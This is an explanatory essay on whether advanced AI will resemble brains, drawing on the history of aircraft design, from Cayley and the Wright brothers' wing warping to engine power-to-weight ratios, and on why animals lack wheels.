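# What engineering history says about whether advanced AI will resemble brains

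## The claim, and what it would mean for AI to resemble a brain

People who debate the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that a machine could be intelligent without working like a brain, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. This comparison is part of an older debate about biomimetics, the use of solutions found in living things to design technology. Some engineers treat animals and plants as a store of tested designs. Others think that copying them mostly wastes time, because machines are made of different materials and do different jobs.

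If advanced AI will have little in common with brains, then research on brains may do little to make AI safe, and people have less reason to expect AI to think as they do. If people can build advanced AI only by learning how the brain works, then AI can advance only as fast as neuroscience does.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

The slogan about flapping wings can express two different claims. The strong claim is that successful technologies do not copy biology, so advanced AI will not be brain-like. The weak claim is that copying an organism is rarely the quickest way to build a working machine. Someone who accepts only the weak claim can still expect the finished machine to have a lot in common with the organism.

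In *Computers Then and Now* (1967), the British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes came close to the strong claim. He said that animals and machines work on quite different principles, and that engineers who looked to animals for inspiration "have usually been misled", citing early flying machines with flapping wings. But he was discussing machines that assemble parts in factories, which he expected to look more like machine tools than like fingers and thumbs, and he made no forecast about minds.

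*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay on forecasting from the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes a version of the weak claim. It argues that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient and baffling designs, even where a simple and wasteful design would serve human purposes almost as well. If so, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI powerful enough to transform the world will be hard to build. The brain would look exactly as it does even if a simple artificial network ten times its size were enough for such AI.

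*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) falls somewhere between the two claims. It treats much of the brain's machinery as incidental and the brain as one solution among others. It advises engineers to ask what any adaptive system has to compute.

The two claims need different evidence. Evidence for the strong claim would have to show that finished machines lack whatever makes the organism work, and even one major technology that runs on the same principle as its living counterpart would count against it. The weak claim is about time and effort, so evidence for it would have to show who succeeded first and what they had copied from the organism.

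### Hayes and Ford's argument

The fullest statement of the aviation argument is *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 paper by the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford. They thought that the goal the mathematician Alan Turing had set for AI in 1950, passing his test, was holding the field back, and they used the history of flight to explain why. In the usual version of the test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which.

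They began by defending the people who had copied birds. Nobody knew how birds flew, except that it always seemed to involve feathers and flapping. Even the beak might have been critical for stability. So it made sense to copy as much of the bird as possible, if only to find out which parts mattered.

Hayes and Ford argue that inventors made progress once they stopped imitating birds and set clear functional goals. The Wright brothers divided the problem of flight into power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, pitch and yaw. They solved these one at a time, using devices that birds lack, such as launch catapults and vertical fins. Once aircraft existed, researchers could run controlled experiments on them, and aerodynamics advanced quickly. According to Hayes and Ford, the idea of the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, came from those experiments. They wrote that a real bird's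 wing is too complex and flexible to suggest the idea, but that anyone who knows the theory can see that a gull's wing is an airfoil.

Hayes and Ford argued that the Turing test repeats the bird-copiers' mistake when the excuse for it no longer holds. An equivalent test for flight would require a machine that nobody could tell from a bird by watching it fly. "No aircraft will pass the Turing Test for flight," they concluded, partly because aircraft are too good, flying at three times the speed of sound, and partly because they cannot land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. A useful program would likewise have to hide its strengths to pass Turing's version. The program that won one Turing-test contest sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced to correct it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford compared such tricks to gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane.

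Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the argument more briefly in their widely used AI textbook. They note that aeronautical engineers do not aim to build aircraft that fly so much like pigeons "that they can fool even other pigeons."

Hayes and Ford's argument supports the weak claim but gives very little support to the strong one. They compared the study of human thought to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering, and computer science to aerodynamics, the theory that covers both kinds of flight. In a later talk, Ford (2019) said that the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing, natural or artificial, and that the laws of thought apply to any reasoner. So they expected brains and thinking machines to obey the same principles.

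### Replies to the aviation argument

One reply is that aeronautics and AI have different goals. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers that includes the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, make this argument in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They point out that aeronautical engineers never set out to achieve "bird-level" flight. The engineers wanted speed, range and cargo capacity, whereas many AI researchers do want human-level intelligence. Engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and settle gently on a branch would do well to "pay very close attention to how birds do it". Zador and colleagues add that the pioneers of aviation, including the Wrights, did study birds.

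The point about goals seems right, and it has become stronger since 1995. Hayes and Ford suggested that human conversation might always be beyond computers, and that this would not mean AI had failed. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, now hold conversations, and their developers want them to do much of what people do. But an engineer who wants to reproduce an animal's ability does not have to copy the animal's method. A drone could conceivably land on a branch using rotors. Zador and colleagues offer advice about where to look for ideas, which can be good advice even if there are other ways forward.

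In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks says he hears the aviation argument so often that he has a stock answer. He replies that aircraft have not solved personal flight, because people still cannot fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, or take off wherever they like without a large and very noisy machine. He writes that "a little more bird would not be all bad." The more recent *Biological Engineering* (2025) partly supports him, reporting that fixed-wing aircraft still hover and manoeuvre poorly compared with animals, while small machines with flapping wings now do better on precision and energy efficiency.

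A similar example suggests the opposite. *More than MACs* (2025), which argues for computer hardware modelled on the nervous system, notes that carrier pigeons delivered small parcels for centuries and that airplanes could not take over the job until drones arrived. But most drones fly with spinning rotors, which pigeons lack, so engineers eventually matched the pigeon at this job without copying it.

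Brooks accepts that a machine with human-level intelligence may not need to work much like a human. He would still study people because they are the only working example of such intelligence and because machines with more in common with us would be easier to understand and live with. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) starts from the case against resemblance but reaches a similar compromise. It takes aircraft as a sign that a machine can perform a biological function without copying the biological form, yet it still favours humanlike designs where people have to interpret an AI system or work with it.

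George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, replies with a comic strip. A flight researcher who refuses to look at birds writes down a mathematical goal for "flight", optimizes for it, and ends up with a catapult. A catapult does send things through the air, and for some purposes it works better than flying, but it isn't what the researcher wanted. George, who worked at the AI company Vicarious, saw the same error in reports of "human-level" game playing. One program had reached that level at the video game Breakout, but even a small change in the brightness of the screen, which human players would hardly notice, made it play much worse.

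The joke is about choosing goals and does not address what sort of machine would meet a well-chosen one. George's other point is more relevant to design. He says people got the idea that flight does not require flapping from watching eagles soar on rising air. If he is right, people learned by watching birds closely that they could leave out the flapping.

### Neurons, synapses and artificial neural networks

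A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, if the signals are strong enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Synapses differ in strength, which is how much effect a signal has on the receiving neuron, and changes in strength are one of the main ways brains learn. According to Zador and colleagues, the human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons of roughly a thousand types, each in contact with thousands of others. Some synapses are so unreliable that they transmit only one signal in ten. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts.

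An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to get its own output:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that shifts the total up or down. The weights correspond roughly to synapse strengths. A common choice for f turns any negative total into zero and leaves positive totals alone. If the graph of f were a straight line instead, any number of layers of units could do no more than a single layer can.

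Training sets the network's weights, which start out random, so its first answers are usually bad. After the network answers an example, the training program measures the error and works backwards through the layers to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to more examples. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is whatever comes next. The finished network's rules are implicit in its weights, and nobody writes them by hand.

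Such a network resembles a brain in some ways but not in others. According to *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), deep learning (training networks with many layers) borrowed from biology the neuron as the unit that passes on information, along with its nonlinear response. But backpropagation, the usual method of sending errors backwards through a network, is biologically implausible, and standard networks struggle to add new knowledge gradually. Whether these networks are "brain-like" depends on how the word is defined.

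### Four levels of resemblance

A machine can resemble an organism at four levels. It can do the same task, use the same physical or computational principle, use the same mechanism, or copy the organism in detail. A hinged nutcracker, for example, resembles a human jaw at some of these levels but not others.

| Level | Nutcracker and jaw | Artificial neural network and brain |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Yes: both can break a nut | Yes, for a growing number of tasks |
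| Same principle | Yes: both squeeze the nut between levers that turn on a hinge | Partly: both learn by changing the strengths of many connections |
| Same mechanism | No: a hand squeezes the far ends of the handles, while jaw muscles pull closer to the hinge | Mostly no: standard networks do not use spikes, and their training method is biologically implausible |
| Copy in detail | No: it has no bone, enamel or muscle | No: that would take a simulation of a particular brain |

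Likeness at one level, such as task or mechanism, does not guarantee likeness at another. A hammer would match the jaw only in its task. Early flapping machines copied the bird's mechanism but could not fly.

The aviation slogan is about mechanism. An airplane doesn't flap its wings, but air moving past them holds it up, as it does a gliding bird. A forum essay, *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, adds blimps to the comparison. A blimp floats because it is lighter than air, so a plane is more like a bird than like a blimp. By the same reasoning, the essay predicts that AI will be more like a brain than like a conventional algorithm. Even if that forecast is wrong, the strong claim fails at the level of principle for aircraft, its usual example.

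The two sides are closer than they sound once it is clear which level of resemblance each argument is about. Hayes and Ford objected to a test that demands complete likeness in behaviour, and to copying details like the beak, but they welcomed shared principles. Zador and colleagues also want engineers to abstract principles from the brain and work out which details to ignore. Their goal is a kind of Turing test, in which an artificial beaver passes if nobody can tell its dam-building from a real beaver's, and Hayes and Ford would presumably dislike that. But the practical disagreement is about whether studying brains is an efficient way to find the principles.

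Others want AI to copy more of the brain's mechanism. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories writes that "the days of weak brain-inspiration are over". He wants algorithms to use the brain's randomness, parallel processing and variety of parts, and he thinks new brain maps and brain-scale hardware will let researchers rule out bad ideas about how the brain works. An engineer could reject that programme and still borrow from biology. In *Should recognizers have ears?*, Hermansky (1998) found that even the speech recognition designers most opposed to imitating the ear were using techniques that mimic properties of human hearing, such as its uneven sensitivity to different frequencies.

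People who reason from machines back to minds can also go wrong by mixing up levels. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that a system can match human performance without sharing the principles behind it, and that an airplane cannot explain how a bird flies because its mechanisms are entirely different. The warning holds for mechanisms, but Hayes and Ford's gull is a counterexample at the level of principle. On their account, people learned what the shape of the gull's wing was for by experimenting with machines.

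Researchers have tried to make "brain-like" measurable. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour is too weak a standard, because very different internal processes can produce the same output. It proposes also comparing a network's internal activity with recordings from brains. Researchers often report such a comparison as a brain similarity score, which measures how well the network's activity matches or predicts the brain's. Because brains differ from one another, the paper proposes measuring the distance between recordings from different animals, then the distance between the network's activity and each animal's recordings. The network passes if a statistical test finds no systematic difference between the two sets of distances.

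This standard is clear, but it counts a failure to detect a difference as success, a weakness Hayes and Ford had already found in Turing's test. With recordings from only a few animals, a mediocre model could pass because there was too little data to reveal how it differed from a brain. The result also depends on which measure of distance the researchers choose, so a network may be brain-like by one measure and not by another. And a system that clearly outperforms people would fail the behavioural half of the standard, however closely its internal activity matched a brain's.

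## Flight: what aircraft took from birds and what they left out

An aircraft needs lift to hold up its weight, thrust to keep it moving through the air, and control to keep it level and on course. Birds do all of this with their wings and tail, while aircraft divide the work among separate parts. Smithsonian Magazine's *How We Lifted Flight from Bird Evolution* (2020) treats inspiration from birds as integral to human flight, yet describes the result as starkly different from bird flight. Both descriptions can be true because inventors borrowed much more from birds for some parts of the aircraft than for others.

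### Lift

A wing holds weight up by pushing air down. The lift it produces is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the wing's speed through it, S is the wing's area, and C is the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the oncoming air. Because speed enters as a square, a wing moving twice as fast produces four times the lift. The equation applies equally to feathers and aluminium.

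The theory of fixed wings began with birds. In 1809 the English baronet George Cayley published the first part of "On Aerial Navigation". *The Wind and Beyond* (Hansen, Taylor and colleagues, 2003), a NASA history of aerodynamics, ranks it as perhaps the most important paper in the history of aeronautics. Cayley weighed many birds and measured their wings. He chose the rook for his calculations because it has almost exactly one square foot of wing for each pound of weight. He estimated that rooks fly at about 34.5 feet per second and can skim at that speed without flapping. With those figures, the modern lift equation gives a lift coefficient of about 0.7, which is reasonable for a gently curved wing.

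Cayley could compare this only with French measurements of flat plates, which the rook's wing outperformed. A flat plate tilted at six degrees would have had to move at about 37 feet per second to carry the same load, and Cayley was convinced that the rook held its wing at a much smaller angle. He suggested that the wing's hollow underside made the difference. According to Hansen and colleagues, nobody before him had appreciated how curvature affects lift.

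Francis Wenham, who later designed the first wind tunnel, explained in 1866 why forward speed matters in flight. He considered a flat surface of 20 square feet carrying 20 pounds, about the size and weight of a pelican. It would sink at 1,320 feet per minute if dropped flat, but probably at less than 88 feet per minute if driven forward edgewise at 30 miles per hour, because it would keep meeting air that it had not yet set in motion. Soaring birds and fixed-wing aircraft both depend on this effect.

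The German engineer Otto Lilienthal turned these ideas into working gliders. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, a history of the Wright brothers, traces his interest to the storks he watched as a boy. His experiments on air pressure showed that a curved wing was better than a flat one, and he drew up a table that builders could use to calculate how much wing area they needed to carry a given weight at a given speed. He called his book *Bird Flight the Basis of the Flying Art*. Between 1891 and 1896 he flew sixteen gliders, covering up to about 750 feet. He died from a fall when one of them stalled.

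Wilbur and Orville Wright began with Lilienthal's table. They recount in *The Early History of the Airplane* that their 1901 glider used his wing curvature but produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They built their own testing apparatus and measured nearly 50 wing surfaces at angles from zero to 45 degrees, in steps of two and a half degrees. Lilienthal's figure for a wing at three degrees was nearly 50 percent too high, and the standard eighteenth-century value for wind pressure was at least 20 percent too high. But he was right that curved wings worked better than flat ones. In a 1919 letter published by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Orville wrote that this wind tunnel work made their first powered machine possible.

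Engineers took the curved wing from birds, but they needed experiments to get the numbers for designing one. Hayes and Ford were right that nobody could learn how much curvature to use by watching birds. However, they were wrong to trace the idea of the airfoil to research on finished aircraft, since Cayley had found it in a rook almost a century before the first airplane.

### Why flapping fails at human scale

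Cayley also made the decisive break with birds in 1799, when he proposed a machine with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, and earlier inventors had assumed that a person would fly by moving wings. Cayley later explained that a bird's breast muscles supply more than two-thirds of its muscular strength, while the muscles that could work wings strapped to a man's arms make up no more than a tenth of his mass. He thought a strong man using all his muscles might just manage to fly, but he saw little use in it.

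Size makes the problem worse. Suppose that someone enlarges a bird to k times its length without changing its shape or materials. Its wing area grows as k², but its weight grows as k³. In level flight lift equals weight, W, so the lowest speed at which the bird can stay up is

v = √(2W / ρSC)

with C at its maximum. W/S grows in proportion to k, so this speed grows as the square root of k. A bird nine times as long has to fly three times as fast. Wenham saw the effect on the Nile, where pelicans took off only with difficulty and an eagle that he had shot at had to run twenty yards before it could leave the ground.

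The power needed for flight is drag multiplied by speed. For a fixed shape, drag is a roughly constant fraction of weight, so the power needed per kilogram grows in proportion to speed, as the square root of k. A kilogram of muscle does about the same amount of work in each contraction whatever the size of the animal, so its power depends on how often it contracts. The turning force that muscles can apply to a wing grows as k³, but the wing's resistance to turning grows as k⁵, so the fastest wingbeat slows in proportion to 1/k. A bird of the same shape but nine times as long would need three times as much power per kilogram and would get one-ninth as much, leaving it short by a factor of 27. Large birds have relatively long wings, which reduce this penalty but do not eliminate it.

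The Wrights came across the problem as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse. They later wrote that a machine twice as long needs eight times the power. That figure accounts only for the extra weight, but each pound also needs about 1.4 times as much power, so the true factor is about eleven.

Even without the scaling problem, people are poorly suited to flying by flapping wings. Wenham calculated that a man holding himself up by beating the air straight down would need wings of 120,000 square feet, even if the wings weighed nothing. Lilienthal tested a flapping machine by hanging it from a counterweight. According to a newspaper item that the Wrights printed in 1890, quoted in *An Inkling of an Idea*, he weighed 160 pounds and could raise himself only when the counterweight supported 80 pounds.

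Fixed-wing aircraft avoid this scaling problem by not keeping a bird's proportions. A rook weighs about a pound. Enlarged to 240 pounds in the same shape, it would have about 39 square feet of wing and need to fly at nearly 60 miles per hour. The Wrights' 1901 glider weighed 240 pounds with its pilot and had 308 square feet of wing. Cloth, wood and wire made such a large, light wing possible, but it was too large for a pilot to flap.

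Engineers have since built flapping aircraft, or ornithopters, that can carry a person, but only barely. In 2006 a piloted machine from the University of Toronto flew for about 14 seconds with help from a small jet engine. In 2010 Todd Reichert, a student there, flew another, the Snowbird, using his legs to flap its wings. After a tow into the air, he stayed up for about 19 seconds and covered 145 metres. The Snowbird's wings spanned 32 metres, almost as much as a small airliner's. Small ornithopters do much better, as the scaling predicts. The Nano Hummingbird, which the American company AeroVironment demonstrated in 2011, weighed 19 grams, hovered and carried a video camera.

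### The propeller

No bird has a propeller, because no animal can grow a part that spins freely on a shaft while blood vessels and nerves run through it. But the Wrights used what they had learned about wings to design their propellers, which they regarded as wings travelling along a spiral course. A propeller's lift points forward and pulls or pushes the aircraft along. Because the propeller always turns the same way, the engine never has to stop and reverse a heavy wing, as it would if the wings flapped.

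The Wright brothers had expected to borrow propeller theory from shipbuilders, but marine engineers had only rules of thumb after a century of using propellers. The brothers argued for months as they worked out their own theory, and sometimes each converted the other, leaving them as far apart as before. Their first propellers turned 66 percent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had achieved.

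They did this without understanding how birds propel themselves. More than a year after the first powered flight, Wilbur was still trying to work out how much power a bird uses (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, letter, January 1905). He had read Cayley's estimate for a crow and suspected it was too low, but lacked the information to finish his own calculation.

### Did the Wrights learn roll control from birds?

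A pilot has to control pitch (nose up or down), yaw (nose left or right) and roll (one wing up and the other down). Balloonists had proposed ship-style rudders for yaw in the eighteenth century, and later inventors turned the rudder on its side to control pitch. Roll had received little attention. Lilienthal balanced by swinging his body beneath the glider, which works less well as the wings get larger.

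More ambitious machines had already failed because their designers neglected control. In October 1890 the French engineer Clément Ader flew his steam-powered Éole, which had wings modelled on a bat's, for 185 feet at a height of about eight inches, but it had no stability. Ader had copied a flying animal's appearance more closely than the Wrights did, but his work did not influence later aircraft.

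The Wrights' answer was wing warping. The pilot twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a larger angle than the other and produced more lift, which rolled the machine. Buzzards do something similar with their wingtips, and many accounts say the Wrights got the idea by watching them. Orville later denied it. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) quotes an undated remark in which he compared learning to fly from birds with learning magic from a magician, saying that once you know the trick, you notice things you had missed. Orville could think of nothing original that he and his brother had learned from birds.

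We can test this against the brothers' papers from 1899 and 1900. Birds helped draw them into the subject. Orville Wright recalled, in a passage reprinted with his *How We Made the First Flight*, that a book on ornithology had aroused their interest in the spring of 1899, and that they could see nothing in a bird that people could not build on a larger scale. On 30 May Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution to ask for reading material. In the letter, reproduced in *Information, Please*, he called birds the most perfectly trained gymnasts in the world, but he did not mention twisting wings.

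In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*, the historian Tom Crouch reconstructs the next few weeks from the brothers' sworn testimony in later patent cases. They dated the general idea of setting the two wings at different angles to June 1899. Orville suggested mounting the wings on geared axles, which Wilbur thought would be too heavy. In late July, Wilbur was handling a small cardboard box and noticed that twisting its ends in opposite directions made the top and bottom twist like a pair of wings. Within about two weeks he had flown a five-foot kite that banked when he moved the sticks in his hands. In the testimony that Crouch quotes, neither brother credits birds with the idea.

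*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900) is a letter of 13 May to the engineer who became the brothers' mentor. In it, Wilbur wrote that his observations led him to believe that a buzzard tipped by a gust regains its balance by twisting its wing tips, which makes it "an animated windmill", and that his own apparatus would use the same principle. Watching birds had also convinced him that they had stronger ways of recovering their balance than shifting their weight, the method Lilienthal used. But he wrote this some nine months after flying the kite, and did not say when he had made the observations.

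Wilbur seems to have been using birds to check his ideas by around September 1900, when he wrote the notes titled *Observations on Soaring*. In May he had thought that birds balance partly by drawing in one wing, but he now wrote that they did not seem to draw in one wing more than the other. He also noted that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, had more trouble in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level. The brothers rejected the V shape for their machines because it helped only in calm air. The surviving notes do not mention twisted wing tips.

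Modern retellings are more definite. The National Park Service history says Wilbur noticed the twisting in 1899, and *An Inkling of an Idea* adds a pigeon that manoeuvred too quickly for weight-shifting to explain. The Shapell Manuscript Foundation introduces Orville's 1919 letter by calling the birds' wing tips crucial to the brothers' success, but in the letter Orville describes how buzzards soar and never mentions their wing tips.

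Orville may have had a reason to play down the birds. From 1909 the Wrights sued competitors for patent infringement, and the defendants argued that wing warping was an old idea. Even Chanute, in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, disputed that the brothers had discovered it, though he gave them "immense credit" for making it work. But Wilbur had made much the same point as Orville in a 1901 lecture, years before any lawsuit. He said that a bird balances so skilfully that people cannot see how, and that they appreciate the skill only when they try to imitate it. He compared watching birds to sitting on a fence and studying a difficult horse, which is safer than riding but produces fewer good riders.

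Birds probably persuaded Wilbur that a flying machine could balance by using its wings instead of its pilot's weight. The papers don't show whether he saw birds twist their wing tips before or after he thought of setting the machine's wings at different angles. The practical method came from the cardboard box, and the brothers' claim to have worked it out themselves seems sound.

Twisting, or warping, the wings as a buzzard does was not enough by itself to control a glider. In 1901 the Wright brothers found that the wing with the larger angle sometimes dropped instead of rising, because it also met more resistance and slowed down. A fixed vertical fin made this worse. They solved the problem with a movable rudder linked to the warping control, and in 1905 they made the two controls independent. Birds have no vertical fin or rudder, so the brothers could not have learned this part of the solution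 by watching them.

### Engine power as a precedent for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, thinks the history of flight also offers a clue about when advanced AI will arrive. A friend had told him that the Wrights succeeded because they studied birds and experimented quickly, but he suspected that engines mattered more. He and an assistant plotted the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time and compared it with that of bird muscle. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up. Kokotajlo concluded that engines determined the decade in which the airplane was invented, although insight and experiment determined who invented it.

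He argues that better engines also make the design problem easier. With an engine a hundred times as powerful for its weight, even a crude, wasteful design could fly. He thinks computing power could do the same for AI, since larger networks with more training leave researchers with less to work out.

The data are rough because Kokotajlo could not find the power or weight of many early engines, used the weight of a whole locomotive for most of his steam-engine figures, and took his figure for muscle from a single species of bird. The Wrights' engine produced 12 horsepower, which is about 100 watts per kilogram at the 200 pounds they had planned as its maximum weight. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle produces roughly a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle at its peak.

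Cayley had proposed nearly the same test in 1809, writing that practical flight required only an engine that produced more power for its weight than animal muscle. He believed that such engines were already within reach and that flying would soon be in general use. But the steam engine he sketched would have produced about 10 watts per kilogram, including the weight of its fuel and water. That was a tenth of what the Wrights' engine later achieved, excluding fuel and water. Power for weight was one of the right variables, but Cayley was wrong about the date by more than ninety years.

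For AI, the equivalent of matching bird muscle would be training a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo deliberately left open how to calculate this. One common way is to express it as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to become a capable adult, then

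10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

The brain figure could easily be a hundred times too high or too low, which would put the milestone anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶.

Training runs passed the central figure in about 2022. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had 540 billion weights and trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴.

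Kokotajlo's optimist character, Shorty, expected human-level AI within a few years of the milestone. PaLM was far from that level. By late 2026, after more than four years of larger training runs and new training methods, AI systems could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. They still did not match people across the whole range of mental work. This outcome is much closer to what Shorty expected than to a forecast that AI would stall until researchers understood the brain. But if the milestone is defined by network size, PaLM had not reached it. In 2021 Kokotajlo put the largest network at a thousandth of the brain's size, and PaLM had only about three times as many weights as GPT-3, so it was still hundreds of times too small.

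### Was control the missing piece?

The Wrights would have disagreed with Kokotajlo about what held flight back. In the 1900 letter, Wilbur told Chanute that flying chiefly required skill rather than machinery, and that people could fly without motors but not without knowledge. In his 1901 lecture, he said wings and engines were already good enough, and the age of flying machines would arrive once someone solved balance and steering. He and Orville flew a powered airplane two years later.

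Hiram Maxim's experiment suggests that power alone was not enough for controlled flight. In 1894 he tested a four-ton biplane with two steam engines of 180 horsepower each. It rose a few inches, broke through its guard rails and crashed. It had nearly three times as much power per pound as the Wrights' 1903 airplane, which had 12 horsepower to lift at least 750 pounds. Hansen and colleagues describe the Wrights' machine as highly marginal in everything except control.

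The time the Wrights spent on each problem can support either view. They had an engine running on a test stand six weeks after they started designing it, while they worked on control from 1899 to 1905, which makes control look like the harder problem. But they could build an engine so quickly only because car makers had spent years improving petrol engines. The 1899 kite was made of pine, cloth and shellac, which Cayley could have bought, so someone could have solved roll control decades earlier. Powered flight would still have had to wait for an engine.

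Kokotajlo answers the objection by imagining a sceptic in 1895 who argues that flight is far off because nobody understands control. The sceptic would have been right that control was necessary but wrong about how long it would take. Kokotajlo says today's sceptics need to show both that AI requires some missing ability and that researchers will not find it soon after they have enough compute. He thinks learning from as little data as people do is one of the better candidates for this missing ability, though it did not convince him.

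This answer works for flight because the Wrights succeeded within about a decade of Maxim's test, but it gives no reason to expect the missing piece to be as easy in other technologies. Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence and says he would like to see a study of other inventions with obvious counterparts in nature. He also formed his view about engines before he collected the data. A single example, chosen because it seemed to fit, can show that such a pattern is possible, but it is very little evidence of how common the pattern is.

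### How closely aircraft resemble birds

Aircraft resemble birds most in how they produce lift. A gliding airplane and a soaring buzzard use the same principle and very nearly the same mechanism, a curved surface held at a small angle to the moving air. They also perform similarly. Orville Wright wrote in 1919 that a buzzard's gliding angle was no better than an airplane's. The similarity does not extend to details such as feathers, bones and joints.

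Aircraft and birds share only the principle of thrust. Propeller blades and flapping wings both act as wings and drive the flyer forward by pushing air backwards, but propeller blades spin instead of flapping.

Early aircraft controlled roll much as birds do, but later designs moved away from the bird's mechanism. The Wrights twisted their aircraft's wings, changing their shape much as a buzzard does. In 1904 the French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie tried to copy a Wright glider, decided that twisting would weaken the wings, and fitted rigid wings with small movable surfaces instead. Other builders adopted these surfaces, now called ailerons, and airliners still use them. Ailerons roll an aircraft by creating more lift on one side than the other, as a buzzard does, but without twisting the whole wing.

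## Moving on land and in water: wheels, legs, propellers and fins

On land, engineers departed from animal designs thousands of years before anyone flew. People were using wheels by about 3500 BC, but no large animal has ever grown one. In *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (2003), the biologist Steven Vogel puts the wheel and axle first among the useful devices that living things never, or hardly ever, produce.

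The wheel is therefore a better example for the strong claim than the airplane. A fixed wing has a counterpart in a soaring bird, while a cart and a horse share little beyond the task of carrying weight over the ground. But wheels do this better than legs only on some kinds of ground.

### Why wheels need roads

A walking animal uses energy even on a level road, because at every step it swings a leg forward, stops it, and catches its own weight as the foot lands. A wheel on a hard surface keeps its load at a constant height and turns without stopping and starting. It loses energy mainly to rolling resistance, which occurs because the wheel and the surface flatten slightly where they touch.

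Soft ground deforms more under a wheel than concrete does, which increases rolling resistance. Resistance is five to eight times as high on medium to hard soil as on concrete, and ten to fifteen times as high on sand. A wheel also presses a continuous rut, while a foot disturbs the ground only where it lands.

Steps are a separate problem. Suppose that a horizontal pull on the axle drags a wheel of radius r, carrying a weight W, up a step of height h. The wheel has to pivot about the edge of the step, which requires a pull of

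F = W√(2rh − h²) / (r − h)

Pulling a wheel over a step one-tenth as high as its radius takes a horizontal force of about half the weight. A step half as high as the radius takes 1.7 times the weight, and no horizontal pull is enough once the step is as high as the axle. In practice, wheels may fail at steps about 80 percent as high as the radius, where the formula gives nearly five times the weight.

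Bigger wheels can roll over bigger obstacles, but an animal's wheels would have to be in proportion to its body. In *Why the Wheels Won't Go* (1983), the biologist Michael LaBarbera pointed out that small obstacles are far more common in nature than large ones. A mouse on wheels would keep hitting bumps as high as its axles on ground that a cart would cross easily.

People have even given up wheels when the ground no longer suited them. Scholtz (2008), in *Scarab beetles at the interface of wheel invention in nature and culture?*, notes that Middle Eastern societies replaced wheels with camels for several hundred years. Roman roads had fallen into disrepair, and without good roads a camel needed less labour and water than an ox cart. More recently, the forestry company Timberjack spent over a decade testing six-legged tree harvesters that could reach places too rough for wheeled ones.

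### Why large animals have no wheels

Scholtz thinks the lack of roads only partly explains why animals don't have wheels, because some habitats are flat and hard, and animals do roll there. A mantis shrimp on the Pacific coast of Panama returns to the sea by somersaulting backwards down the beach. Dung beetles roll balls of dung for several metres, a behaviour that evolved independently several times.

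A second explanation is the supply problem that also keeps birds from growing propellers. In *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?*, Wolchover quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins as saying that the blood vessels and nerves would tie themselves in knots. Muscles add to the problem because they work by shortening between two attachment points, so they could turn a wheel only through something like a crank.

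Scholtz does not think this rules wheels out either. An animal could make a wheel from dead material such as horn, which needs no blood, and lubricate it with a gland. Earthworms already produce a ring of mucus that comes loose from the body. Such a wheel could not drive itself, but the animal could push itself along with another part of its body, as a skater does.

The remaining explanation is that such a wheel would be hard to evolve. Evolution works in small steps, which is one of several constraints that Vogel describes, and natural selection tends to remove changes that make an animal worse off. A leg halfway to becoming a wheel would work badly as a leg and would not yet roll. An engineer, by contrast, can put up with years of useless prototypes. This explanation holds up better against Scholtz's objections than the other two, although it is hard to test.

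The bacterial flagellum fits all three. Many bacteria swim by spinning a corkscrew-shaped filament, which works as a propeller. A motor at its base runs on the flow of protons (hydrogen ions) across the cell membrane and can drive the cell up to 60 cell lengths per second. A bacterium needs no roads, and it is so small that nutrients reach its parts by diffusion, without blood vessels. The motor may also have evolved through a useful halfway stage, since some of its parts seem to come from a structure bacteria used to inject toxins into other cells.

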